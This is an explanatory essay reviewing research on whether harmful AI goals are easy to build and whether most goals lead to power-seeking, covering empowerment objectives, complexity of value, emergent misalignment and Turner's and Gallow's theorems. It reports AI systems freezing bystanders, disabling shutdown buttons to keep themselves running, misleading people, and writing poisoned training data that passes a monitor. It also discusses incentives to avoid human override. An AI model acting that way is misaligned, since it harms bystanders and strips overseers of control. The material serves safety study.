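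In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they preferred this assistant to the same model without the training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The programmers accepted 8.08 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other model's. They also deleted less of what they accepted, 9.6 characters per suggestion compared with 12.9. But the trained assistant made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so people accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, roughly 17 compared with 21. They seem to have valued being interrupted less.

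This assistant learned to imitate stretches of programs that another language model had written, so it isn't a utility maximiser in Omohundro's sense. The researchers used empowerment to choose those stretches. Ellis and colleagues warned that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent.

### Who loses when one person gains

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a second person. Its worlds are small grids with walls, movable boxes, a user whom the assistant serves, and a bystander. Each person earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some grids must collect a key first. The rewards are independent, and both people can stand on the goal at once, so one person's success doesn't prevent the other's. The assistant isn't told anyone's goal. It estimates the user's empowerment by simulating random moves, and learns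 by trial and error to increase it.

In one grid, the user starts trapped behind boxes. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, which frees the user but blocks the corridor that the bystander needs. The user's empowerment and reward rise, while the bystander's fall. Yang and colleagues noted that the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective did not reward this.

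The bystander also lost empowerment when the assistant could only push boxes, and when it had no body and could move any box on the grid. In a fourth grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and did so more often as training went on. Three other measures of the user's options gave the same result in all four grids. When Yang and colleagues moved the key and goal around the first grid to make 110 versions, the bystander lost empowerment in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, where the assistant couldn't push the box over it.

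They then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 harmful versions, the bystander now gained empowerment in 52 per cent and saw no significant change in the rest. This removed most of the harm, but it also made the assistant less useful to the user, whose reward was significantly lower than under the original objective. The approach would be harder to use in a hospital, where the assistant would have to know what every patient and visitor could do.

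### From a corridor to a capable machine

A single grid where harm occurs is enough to refute the idea that an objective is harmless because it makes no assumptions about people's goals, but it can't show how often such harm would occur in a home or hospital. Yang and colleagues designed the first grids by hand, and the harm depended on a corridor only one person could use at a time. They also wrote a program that generates random grids, but it looks for starting squares where boxes can trap the user, so its grids aren't a neutral sample either.

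The assistant's abilities were also limited. It trained in about three minutes on one graphics card, and its designers supplied every action it could take, including freezing. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about what the objective rewards, but not about what a cleverer machine would think of. Such a machine might find a way to free the user without touching the corridor, but it would have no reason to prefer that way if both ways were equally good for the user. It might also find methods of control that the grid doesn't contain. The simulated people followed fixed navigation rules and couldn't ask the assistant to move the box, as people in a real corridor would.

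### Control over things that matter

Even with only one person, human empowerment can reward the wrong kind of control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a hypothetical person with four possible goals and three moves. A robot can activate either the controls that lead to the goals or a board of seven switches that do nothing useful.

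With the switchboard, the person has eight choices at each of the three moves: flip one of the switches or none. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the useful controls, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or do nothing, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore provides the switchboard, and the person reaches none of their goals.

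Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed measuring people's ability to reach goals instead. Their cautious judgement was that a machine that tends to increase this kind of power, without always choosing the highest-scoring action, might be safer than one that pursues a utility function directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, developed the measure further. With the setting they favoured, one person's power is:

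I = log₂ [C(g₁)² + C(g₂)² + …]

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, reduced for any delay. Someone who is sure to reach either of two goals if they try has one bit of power. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of reaching any of four goals has zero bits, because the squares of the four probabilities add up to 1. The switchboard now adds no power unless the designer's list of possible goals includes particular patterns of switches.

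To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham used a formula that gives most weight to those who have least:

P = −log₂ [2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …]

The number ξ sets how strongly the machine avoids inequality. If ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1, while one person with 4 bits and another with none give about −0.09. Under this formula, an assistant would have a strong reason not to trap a bystander to give its user more options.

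Heitzig and Potham used several small models to work out what a machine with this objective would do. If people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, it would ask for confirmation once before acting. It would usually let people pause it. But for most settings of the model, it would disable a button that would destroy it, because once destroyed it could never again add to people's power. A goal that refers only to human power therefore gives the machine a reason to protect itself, much as the chess robot's goal did.

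They also expected that the machine might gain more power than the people it served, for example by making discoveries only it could understand. It might even mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham called for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach, including the machine's model of human behaviour and its list of possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did not claim that any of the measures they compared was a safe objective by itself.

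## Is a harmful system really no harder to build than a safe one?

Omohundro makes four claims in comparing harmful and safe systems: harmful goals can be stated briefly, a small edit can make a safe design harmful, harmful systems are no less capable than safe ones, and safety restrictions use up resources. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### How long is a description of what people value?

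Yudkowsky (2011) observed in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that people new to the problem of making a superintelligent machine beneficial often propose a simple design they think is enough. He argued that the problem is solvable, "but not simply or trivially so", and that a wise designer would have the machine learn human values in detail.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the idea more exactly by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A million 1s in a row have low complexity because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The thesis is that if a machine could pursue a goal with good results without consulting people further, even the shortest description of that goal would be long.

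The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods. A designer who replaces the list with one item, such as happiness, can't count on it to bring the others. A weak machine built to maximize only happiness might give people more freedom, since that makes them a little happier. A powerful one could produce more happiness by making a huge number of brains and fixing each at maximum happiness, and freedom would disappear.

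Arbital describes a hypothetical designer trying to rule out such results. The machine first proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The designer explains that relationships have to be real, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the designer's answers adds information that the earlier ones lacked.

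The entry also makes a counting argument. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one string in 10²⁴ can be produced by a program at least ten bytes shorter. Arbital concluded from a similar count that we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail. But the count applies only to strings picked at random. Ordinary software compresses English prose to less than half its length because prose has regularities, and values that came from evolution and culture may have them too.

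In principle, a fairly short program could find human values by re-running evolution many times and picking out a species like ours. Arbital excluded this program because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing and might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

A long description would matter less if a designer could get most of the benefit from most of the description. According to Arbital, value is fragile, so a machine with 950 of the necessary 1,000 bytes might produce none of it, for example if the missing bytes specified that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy the result. The example shows only that some omissions would be disastrous, since the loss depends on which bytes are missing.

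### Short goals that are safe

Omohundro compared harmful systems with safe ones, but a safe system doesn't need everything on Frankena's list. A machine whose only goal is to switch itself off has a very short utility function and would probably do no damage, but it would also be useless. The claim that harmful systems have shorter descriptions therefore holds only if they are compared with systems that are both safe and useful.

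In the discussion below Arbital's entry, one reader doubted that the complexity of human values should affect how engineers build machines. The reader argued that even if everyone on Earth wanted only diamonds, nobody would be confident enough in a formula for "diamond" to commit to it permanently. The reply was that complexity would still matter if it interfered with modest requests, such as having a machine paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars, or having it pause safely when somebody presses the pause button.

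A designer could tell the chess robot to win games without doing anything people would seriously object to. This instruction is short only if the machine has already learned what people object to. For a machine that has learned nothing about people, a full description might be enormous. Much the same is true of harmful goals, because a word like "diamond" also means nothing to a machine that has never learned it.

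### Why "make diamonds" is hard to state

Diamond seems an ideal test case because chemists can define it exactly. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons. It defines a machine's utility as the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, with time measured as relativity requires. A machine that maximised this number would have no reason to spare anything that contained carbon or could help it get more carbon.

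Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why a written definition is not enough to build the machine. Suppose an agent has unlimited computing power and considers every program that might be generating its sensor readings, as the theoretical agent AIXI does. It gives most weight to the simpler programs that predict its readings correctly. One of them might contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but the designer has no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. The designer understands only the program's output, which predicts the signal from the agent's webcam. If the designer rewards pictures of diamonds instead, the agent can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

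The designer might try to avoid this by choosing the form of the agent's world model in advance. Suppose the agent considers only universes made of indivisible atoms and represents each carbon atom by the number 6. The designer can then write a utility function that counts every 6 bonded to exactly four other 6s.

The agent runs into a problem when experiments reveal that atoms have parts. It can't adopt nuclear physics, because every universe it considers is made of indivisible atoms. The simplest explanation left to it is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics for the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital does not predict what such an agent would do to our universe.

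When human chemists made the same discovery, they decided that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons and their electrons. According to Arbital, there was no known formula that would make a machine update its goal in this sensible way. This is difficult partly because the update may require a value judgement. A diamond maximiser that discovered neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. The problem can also arise without new physics. A practical machine would use a model of wings to design an aeroplane and a model of atoms to do chemistry, and it might reorganise these models to save computing time. The designer's definition could then stop referring to anything in them.

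The problem weakens the claim that harmful goals are easy to design, because a goal that can be stated in two sentences of English may have no known translation into code. The problem would apply to three terms in the greedy system's goal, "matter", "free energy" and "control".

However, a mistake in specifying a harmful system's goal often leaves the system just as harmful. A machine that confuses diamond with graphite may still take the Earth apart for carbon, whereas one that confuses people with mannequins is no longer safe. Some simple goals also avoid the problem of identifying objects in the world completely. A designer can tell AIXI to maximize a number on one of its input wires, since the agent already represents the wire's signal. If that agent could act on the world, it would have reason to secure the wire, the power supply and anything else that kept the number high.

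### Asking a machine that already knows

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that designers let machines learn human concepts from examples. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and designers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as values. Yudkowsky, who discussed the proposal in *Magical Categories*, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build the recognition it needed.

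Large language models have made Hibbard's reply much stronger. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what people mean, even when their literal words would allow something else. He argued that developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as a "human value function" about as accurate as an average person's judgement.

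Barnett was criticising researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, because he thought they had presented writing down such a function as one of the main difficulties. He cited a 2017 talk by the institute's Nate Soares, who said that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room because the goal Mickey gave it leaves out other things he cares about. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value is a reason to let machines learn human values instead of writing them by hand, but shows little about how hard alignment is.

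His argument implies that we should measure a goal's length by what developers must add to a machine they have already built. An instruction to rate an outcome as thoughtful people would rate it takes fewer than a hundred characters. The language model that interprets it is an enormous file, but developers have already built it to make the machine useful. An instruction to rate an outcome by the amount of diamond in it is about as short. If the machine can use either instruction, the harmful goal is no longer much shorter than the safe one.

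A language model that is accurate enough to give advice may still be too inaccurate for a powerful optimiser to rely on. Suppose a model rates a million plans, ten of which are excellent and receive the top score. It also mistakenly gives the top score to one in every 10,000 of the others, or about 100 plans. A machine that picks any plan with the top score will pick a wrongly rated one about ten times in eleven. If the model had rated only a hundred ordinary plans, the chance of any such mistake would have been about 1 per cent. A machine that can search more plans therefore needs a more accurate model to rate them.

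Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand judgement much better than a human's. He stated his argument more clearly a year later, when he wrote that people who worried about AI safety around 2015 commonly expected a machine to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. He argued that present language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, so that worry describes them poorly. This argument is about observed behaviour and doesn't depend on anyone connecting a language model to a utility maximiser.

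### Understanding a value and acting on it

The usual reply to Barnett is that a machine can know what people value without being motivated by it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had compared this to people's attitude to their own evolution. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because it led to reproduction, but people who learn this don't conclude that they should stop using contraception. In the same way, a machine could understand exactly what its designers meant and still pursue whatever goals its training had produced.

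Barnett accepted the distinction and did not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values. He answered that its critics had treated both specifying the right function and getting a machine to pursue it as difficult, and that specifying it now looked easier. Arbital had earlier warned that a machine that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere may have learned only to say what makes its programmers trust it. But GPT-4 learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its answers don't come from nowhere.

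In Omohundro's recipe, the utility function is a separate part, so a designer could connect the language model's ratings to it directly. Developers of language models instead adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and no single component of the result contains its goal. That makes a good goal harder to install, but it would also make the diamond goal harder to install. Soares has said that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, and much less of it is choosing the goal. If so, someone trying to train a greedy system would face most of the difficulty of training a safe one.

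In January 2016, Omohundro wrote about aligning a machine's goals with human values, "I've seen no evidence that it's extremely hard". He added that simple proposals tend to create complicated incentives that lead back to the same behaviour. His remark about difficulty is consistent with his 2014 claim, because a safe system could be harder to build than a harmful one without being extremely hard.

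### A reversed sign

The claim about small edits is easiest to understand in a design with a separate utility function. Once engineers have built a powerful machine that wins chess games, someone can replace the line of code that counts wins without changing the planning software. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described an accidental edit of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

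They were training the language model GPT-2 to continue pieces of text in ways that people would rate highly. The training score had two parts. One was a predicted human rating, r. The other was a penalty for drifting away from natural language, which we can write as β × K, where K measures the drift and β sets the strength of the penalty. The intended score was:

score = r − β × K

Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training favoured natural language that would get low ratings. The table shows the effect with invented numbers and β = 0.1.

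| Text | r | K | Intended score, r − 0.1K | Whole score reversed, −r + 0.1K | Effect of the bug, −r − 0.1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant sentence | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 80 | −9 | 9 | −7 |

If the bug had reversed the whole score, gibberish would have scored highest and the model would have been useless. Instead, the explicit sentence scored highest. The researchers had told their human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when it was given an innocent opening to continue.

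The harmful version needed no design work of its own because it reused the safe version's ratings, which showed what people most wanted to avoid, and its penalty, which kept the sentences fluent. Similarly, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that software for designing medicines could propose toxic molecules once they changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it.

Both cases support Omohundro's claim about small edits, though someone first has to build a good score. An equally small edit, restoring the sign, makes the system safe again. Accidents are more likely to make a safe system harmful than the reverse, because a working safe design usually has many more ways to go wrong than to improve. Anyone who read GPT-2's output could see that it had failed, but engineers would get no such warning from a machine that behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction.

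### Narrow training with broad effects

A modern language model has no line of code that specifies its goal, but a small amount of extra training can change its behaviour broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training, known as fine-tuning, on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under other conditions too, including when models that reason step by step were trained by trial and error.

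Other kinds of training can have the same effect as training on insecure code. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in one narrow area, such as cybersecurity, and found that broad misalignment could follow. An engineer might make a change like this because security professionals had complained about unhelpful refusals.

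A model may not learn only a narrow habit, even when its training examples require nothing more. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to see whether the model would learn just the habit. They compared runs by training loss, which measures how poorly a model fits its training examples. They found no strong run that fitted the examples equally well or better while staying better aligned on other questions. A narrow solution may still exist, but these schedules did not lead to it.

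Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity in partly similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. The activity that a test question produced before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned the answer would be afterwards. Some of the damage therefore seems to depend on how knowledge was organised in the original model.

How far the misalignment spreads also depends on the task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers used artificial tasks in five domains, each with an aligned and a misaligned way of answering. They fine-tuned an aligned model on misaligned answers from one domain and tested it on the others. Misalignment spread more from tasks the model had already learned to answer well than from tasks it found hard, though the researchers noted that the hard tasks may have been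 harder to misalign in the first place. If the pattern holds more widely, training a model on the opposite of good behaviour may cause broader misalignment when the model has learned that behaviour thoroughly, much as the careful ratings used to train GPT-2 made its output worse when the sign was reversed.

These results challenge part of the argument from complexity. Arbital argued that factual reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer explanations that are simple and match the evidence, but that values have no such core, so good behaviour on some moral problems won't reliably carry over to others. If a language model stored its good behaviour as many unrelated habits, however, training it to write bad code should not have changed its other behaviour. The fact that bad behaviour spread suggests that the models represent various kinds of it as related. Good behaviour might spread in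 the same way, which would help developers, but a shared representation may not cover every case people care about.

Repairs may also be less complete than they look. In one technique, inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during the bad training to account for the bad behaviour, such as telling the model that it is a malicious assistant. They hope the model will behave normally once the instruction is removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with this kind of instruction. They still gave misaligned answers under several other instructions, even ones that mentioned neither insecure code nor malice. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. A developer who tested only the most common settings could therefore approve a model that was still misaligned in others.

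Developers can screen training data before using it, but screening can miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a version of the AI model Claude to write data that would pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor. The monitor was similar to those that Anthropic, Claude's developer, uses in production alongside other defences. Nobody deployed the resulting models.

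Together, the experiments support a weaker version of Omohundro's claim. People with access to a model's training can make its behaviour broadly worse, even unintentionally, with far less effort than it took to build the model. But a model can give malicious answers without maximising a harmful utility function, and none of the experiments turned a language model into anything like a greedy system, with one lasting goal and plans for reaching it.

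### What safety costs

Omohundro expected restrictions to make a system weaker. He reasoned that if two machines have the same goal and resources and both plan perfectly, the one that may use only some of the available actions can't do better than the one that may use all of them. Safety checks also take computing power. A machine that uses 10 per cent of its computing power on checks needs about 11 per cent more than an unchecked machine to have the same amount left for its work.

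The comparison changes when other people can respond. An electricity company may refuse to supply a chess robot known for breaking into computers, and opponents may refuse to play it. A robot with a restriction that everyone can verify might get more electricity and play more games than one without it. Omohundro's argument therefore applies better to open conflict, where nobody is offering contracts, than to ordinary business.

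Training that makes a machine safer may also make it easier to sell. Ziegler and colleagues used human ratings to improve how GPT-2 continued stories and summarised news articles, and considered the technique important "both from a capability and safety perspective". Customers generally want a machine that does what they meant, so they have their own reasons to pay for part of what safety requires. But a safe machine is less useful to a customer who wants help with something harmful.

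Anthropic tested more directly what it takes to make a system safer. It asked AI agents to develop training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed, so raising a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 would close half the gap. The agents' methods improved safety scores while preserving the capabilities that Anthropic tested. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did better than ideas from experienced human researchers.

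These results are evidence against a large, unavoidable penalty for making a system safe, but only for the kinds of safety and capability tested. Anthropic acknowledged that the methods may have damaged important abilities it did not measure. It also had not tested whether the improvements would last if the model was then trained extensively on other tasks. And Omohundro was writing about restrictions that *guarantee* safety, such as mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. A method that closes most of a gap on a test gives no such guarantee, and providing one could still be very difficult even if average behaviour is easy to improve.

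The claim that harmful systems are no less capable than safe ones has better support if it means only that a bad goal doesn't prevent good planning. The bug gave GPT-2 the wrong goal but left its language skills intact, so it still wrote fluent sentences. It is less clear that harmful systems would be the most capable ones, because developers and customers put far more money into systems they believe will do what they want. A harmful system would have to obtain comparable resources secretly, or look useful enough that people kept supplying it.

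### How long a head start lasts

Safe systems could make up for their restrictions by starting with more resources. Omohundro listed three opportunities to stop a harmful system: before anyone creates it, early in its deployment, and after it has gained significant resources. A head start could give defenders the extra resources they would need to win a fight, but how long they stay ahead depends on what kind of disadvantage their restrictions impose.

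Suppose safe and harmful systems start at the same size and can double their resources every three months, but the safe ones start a year earlier. When the harmful system appears, the safe ones have sixteen times its resources. If safety takes up a fixed 20 per cent of whatever they have, without slowing their growth, their usable advantage stays at 12.8 to one.

Now suppose that safety slows growth instead, so that safe systems complete only 80 per cent as many doublings in the same time. They start with about nine times the harmful system's resources, but this advantage shrinks every year. If defenders need three times the harmful system's resources to win, they have about two years to act. The harmful system catches up after four years. The time it takes to catch up depends only on the length of the head start and the share of growth lost, not on how quickly resources double.

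| Growth lost to safety | Time for a harmful system to overcome a one-year head start |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 19 years |
| 20 per cent | 4 years |
| 50 per cent | 1 year |

A small disadvantage that compounds can therefore matter more in the long run than a larger one that doesn't. The calculation leaves out what the defenders might do with their advantage. They could find the harmful system early, cut off its supplies or prevent its creation, which would stop its later growth. Omohundro also expected peaceful negotiation to be much more likely to succeed if the systems enforcing a society's rules were clearly strong enough to win a fight.

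Defenders would have to act much faster if machines could copy themselves quickly. Omohundro cited Drexler's design for a manufacturing system, which nobody has built, that would produce a kilogram of precisely built material an hour using 1.3 kilowatts of power. If the system weighed one kilogram and could copy itself, the number of systems would double every hour and grow about a thousandfold in ten hours. A defender who started with a thousandfold advantage and did nothing during that time would lose it.

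Resources also help defenders only if their own systems are reliable. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one model to watch for harmful systems, and the model has a flaw that appears only under certain instructions, the kind of flaw described in *Conditional misalignment*. An attacker who discovered those instructions might turn many of the copies against the company at once, so that the company's extra resources would help the attacker.

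## Do most possible goals lead to seizing power?

Omohundro wrote that most simple utility functions cause harmful behaviour. His reason, given elsewhere in the same preprint, was that "most goals require physical and computational resources". This is a judgement about the goals that come to mind, not a count of utility functions. "Most" could mean a majority of all possible utility functions, of the short ones, or of the ones designers would choose. A claim could be true of most functions in one of these groups but not in another, since a goal that is very rare among possible functions could still be very popular with engineers.

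Even a claim about all possible utility functions needs a rule for counting them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow proved that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. For example, a robot choosing between tea and coffee might value coffee at 1 and tea at 2, 3, or any higher number, or the other way round. We therefore can't tell which collection is larger simply by counting.

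### Counting by shuffling rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known rule. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a machine moves step by step among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, which the machine collects whenever it is in that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the machine values later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later is worth 90 per cent as much. If γ is 1, the machine maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.

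In their main example, which we can picture as a robot in a corridor, there are three options:

- Shutdown: the robot stays off forever.
- The left room: the robot passes through a doorway to a front corner, where it can stay. It can also visit the back corner, but has to return to the front one at the next step.
- The right room: the robot passes through a doorway and can stay in either of two corners or move between them.

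The robot can't leave a room once it has entered, so there are four places where it could stay forever: shutdown, one corner on the left and two on the right. Suppose these places get rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and every other state gets zero. Of the 24 possible orders, the highest reward is at shutdown in six, in the left room in six and in the right room in twelve. A robot that maximises its average reward goes wherever the 4 is, so it avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases.

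Turner and colleagues generalised this by considering every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. In their sense, "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the first option as favour the second.

At least as many reward functions favor going right as going left, because each one that favors left can be paired with a different one that favors right. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, we can swap the rewards of the two doorways, and swap the rewards of the left corners with those of the right corners. The robot can then earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left before, so going right is strictly better. The right room also lets the robot stay in a second corner, so some additional reward functions favor going right. The argument works for any discount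 rate.

The shutdown result applies to robots that maximise average reward. If a robot maximises only its reward at the next step, it compares the two doorways and the shutdown state on equal terms, and random rewards give it no reason to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in this example, avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised that fraction to at least three quarters. They suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player has thousands of possible futures.

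Most of these reward functions favour avoiding shutdown only because shutdown is a single final state among many. The same theorem implies that most reward functions would not make a robot stand forever at the exact centre of a room, since the best place is usually somewhere else.

### What the theorem means by power

Turner and colleagues defined power as the average ability to achieve goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

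R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s, γ) is the highest total of discounted rewards the machine can collect from there. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. It subtracts R(s) because the machine is already in state s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A robot in a corner of the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. A very patient robot in the front corner of the left room has a power of 7/12, or about 0.58, because it can collect the back corner's reward only every other step.

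This measure differs from empowerment, which depends on how many steps ahead the designer chooses to look. Turner and colleagues described two situations with equal empowerment, only one of which lets the machine choose an early reward and a late one independently. Their measure assigns a higher power score to that situation.

The route that gives an agent more power isn't always the best choice, because it can take longer. In another example from the paper, one route gives the agent three places to settle, and a second route leads more directly to two of the same three. With random rewards, the first route gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but is the best choice only a third of the time.

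The definition also doesn't refer to anyone else. The robot in the right room has more power than the one in the left room, but nobody has lost anything.

### What the theorem leaves as a conjecture

The theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that machines that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They wrote that they did not yet understand when a machine that seeks power would take it from others. The resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares does cover taking resources from others, but whether the agent does so depends on how much it values what it would take.

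The theorems also assume a machine that observes everything and always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a choice between two paths. The left path leads to two places that are easy to find. The right path leads to three, but the machine can reach two of them only by picking one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards, a perfect planner has more power on the right, 3/4 compared with 2/3. A machine that learns by trial and error will probably find only one place on the right, where its power is then 1/2, so it does better on the left. Turner later came to think that focusing on perfect planners was misleading for alignment work. His paper with Tadepalli extended the argument to many other ways of making decisions.

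Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to choose a good reward function rather than shuffle rewards, so some shuffled versions are much more likely to occur than others. They added that it may still be hard to find a version that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Random desires produce biases

Gallow drew goals at random instead of shuffling them. He imagined a superintelligent machine called Sia and assigned a random value to each complete way the world could go. Every such world has the same expected value, and its actual value is equally likely to fall any given amount above or below that average. Knowing the value of one world doesn't help predict the values of the others.

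If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to choose either one, even if one is to seize the world's computers and the other is to make tea. The difference between their expected utilities is a sum of random numbers that are each as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum is also equally likely to be positive or negative.

Sia's choices become somewhat predictable when she has more options or makes several choices in a row. Gallow found three biases.

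Sia is more likely to choose actions that have less uncertain results. If an action could lead to many worlds, its expected utility is an average of many random values. High and low values tend to cancel out, so this average is less often the highest among the available actions. Suppose one action has only one possible result, another has two equally likely results and a third has four. If the values follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses these actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, the figures Gallow gave in an illustration.

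Sia is also more likely to choose actions that give her more options later. Suppose a different prize is available on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to the other four, so she has an 80 per cent chance of waiting.

Finally, Sia tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that makes her choose the first prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her one fixed outcome. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the general principle behind this bias, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

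These biases don't guarantee which action Sia will choose. Gallow proved that in a choice among n actions, Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. With three actions, that is at least 25 per cent each. He also warned against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

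### Is power among the favoured means?

Gallow did not find a bias towards survival, resources or power. He agreed that such things would often be useful, but thought we could infer little from this about whether Sia would pursue them. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, yet he doesn't try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. If we define power as whatever helps an agent reach its goals without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, but in that sense even free birthday candles are useful.

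Gallow gave an example where the bias towards having more choices, which may look like a bias towards power, leads to danger. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible futures, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play at the first stage than to take the safe option. Gallow also doubted that getting rid of people would give a machine more choices, because agents constantly force decisions on each other.

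Gallow's results depend on treating the value of each world as independent of the others, which isn't true of real goals. If we learn that a machine greatly values a world with a thousand chess wins, we can predict that it also values a nearly identical world where a different person wears a blue shirt. An agent whose goal groups worlds together like this may strongly prefer one of two actions that would have even odds under his assumptions.

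*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't rely on random goals. It treats people's ability to override a machine as a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal is, and uses assumptions about the machine's persistence to derive an incentive to avoid human control. The paper concedes that the size of this incentive is an open question. The size matters because a machine with a slight reason to avoid human control may have much stronger reasons to accept it, such as needing people to supply its electricity.

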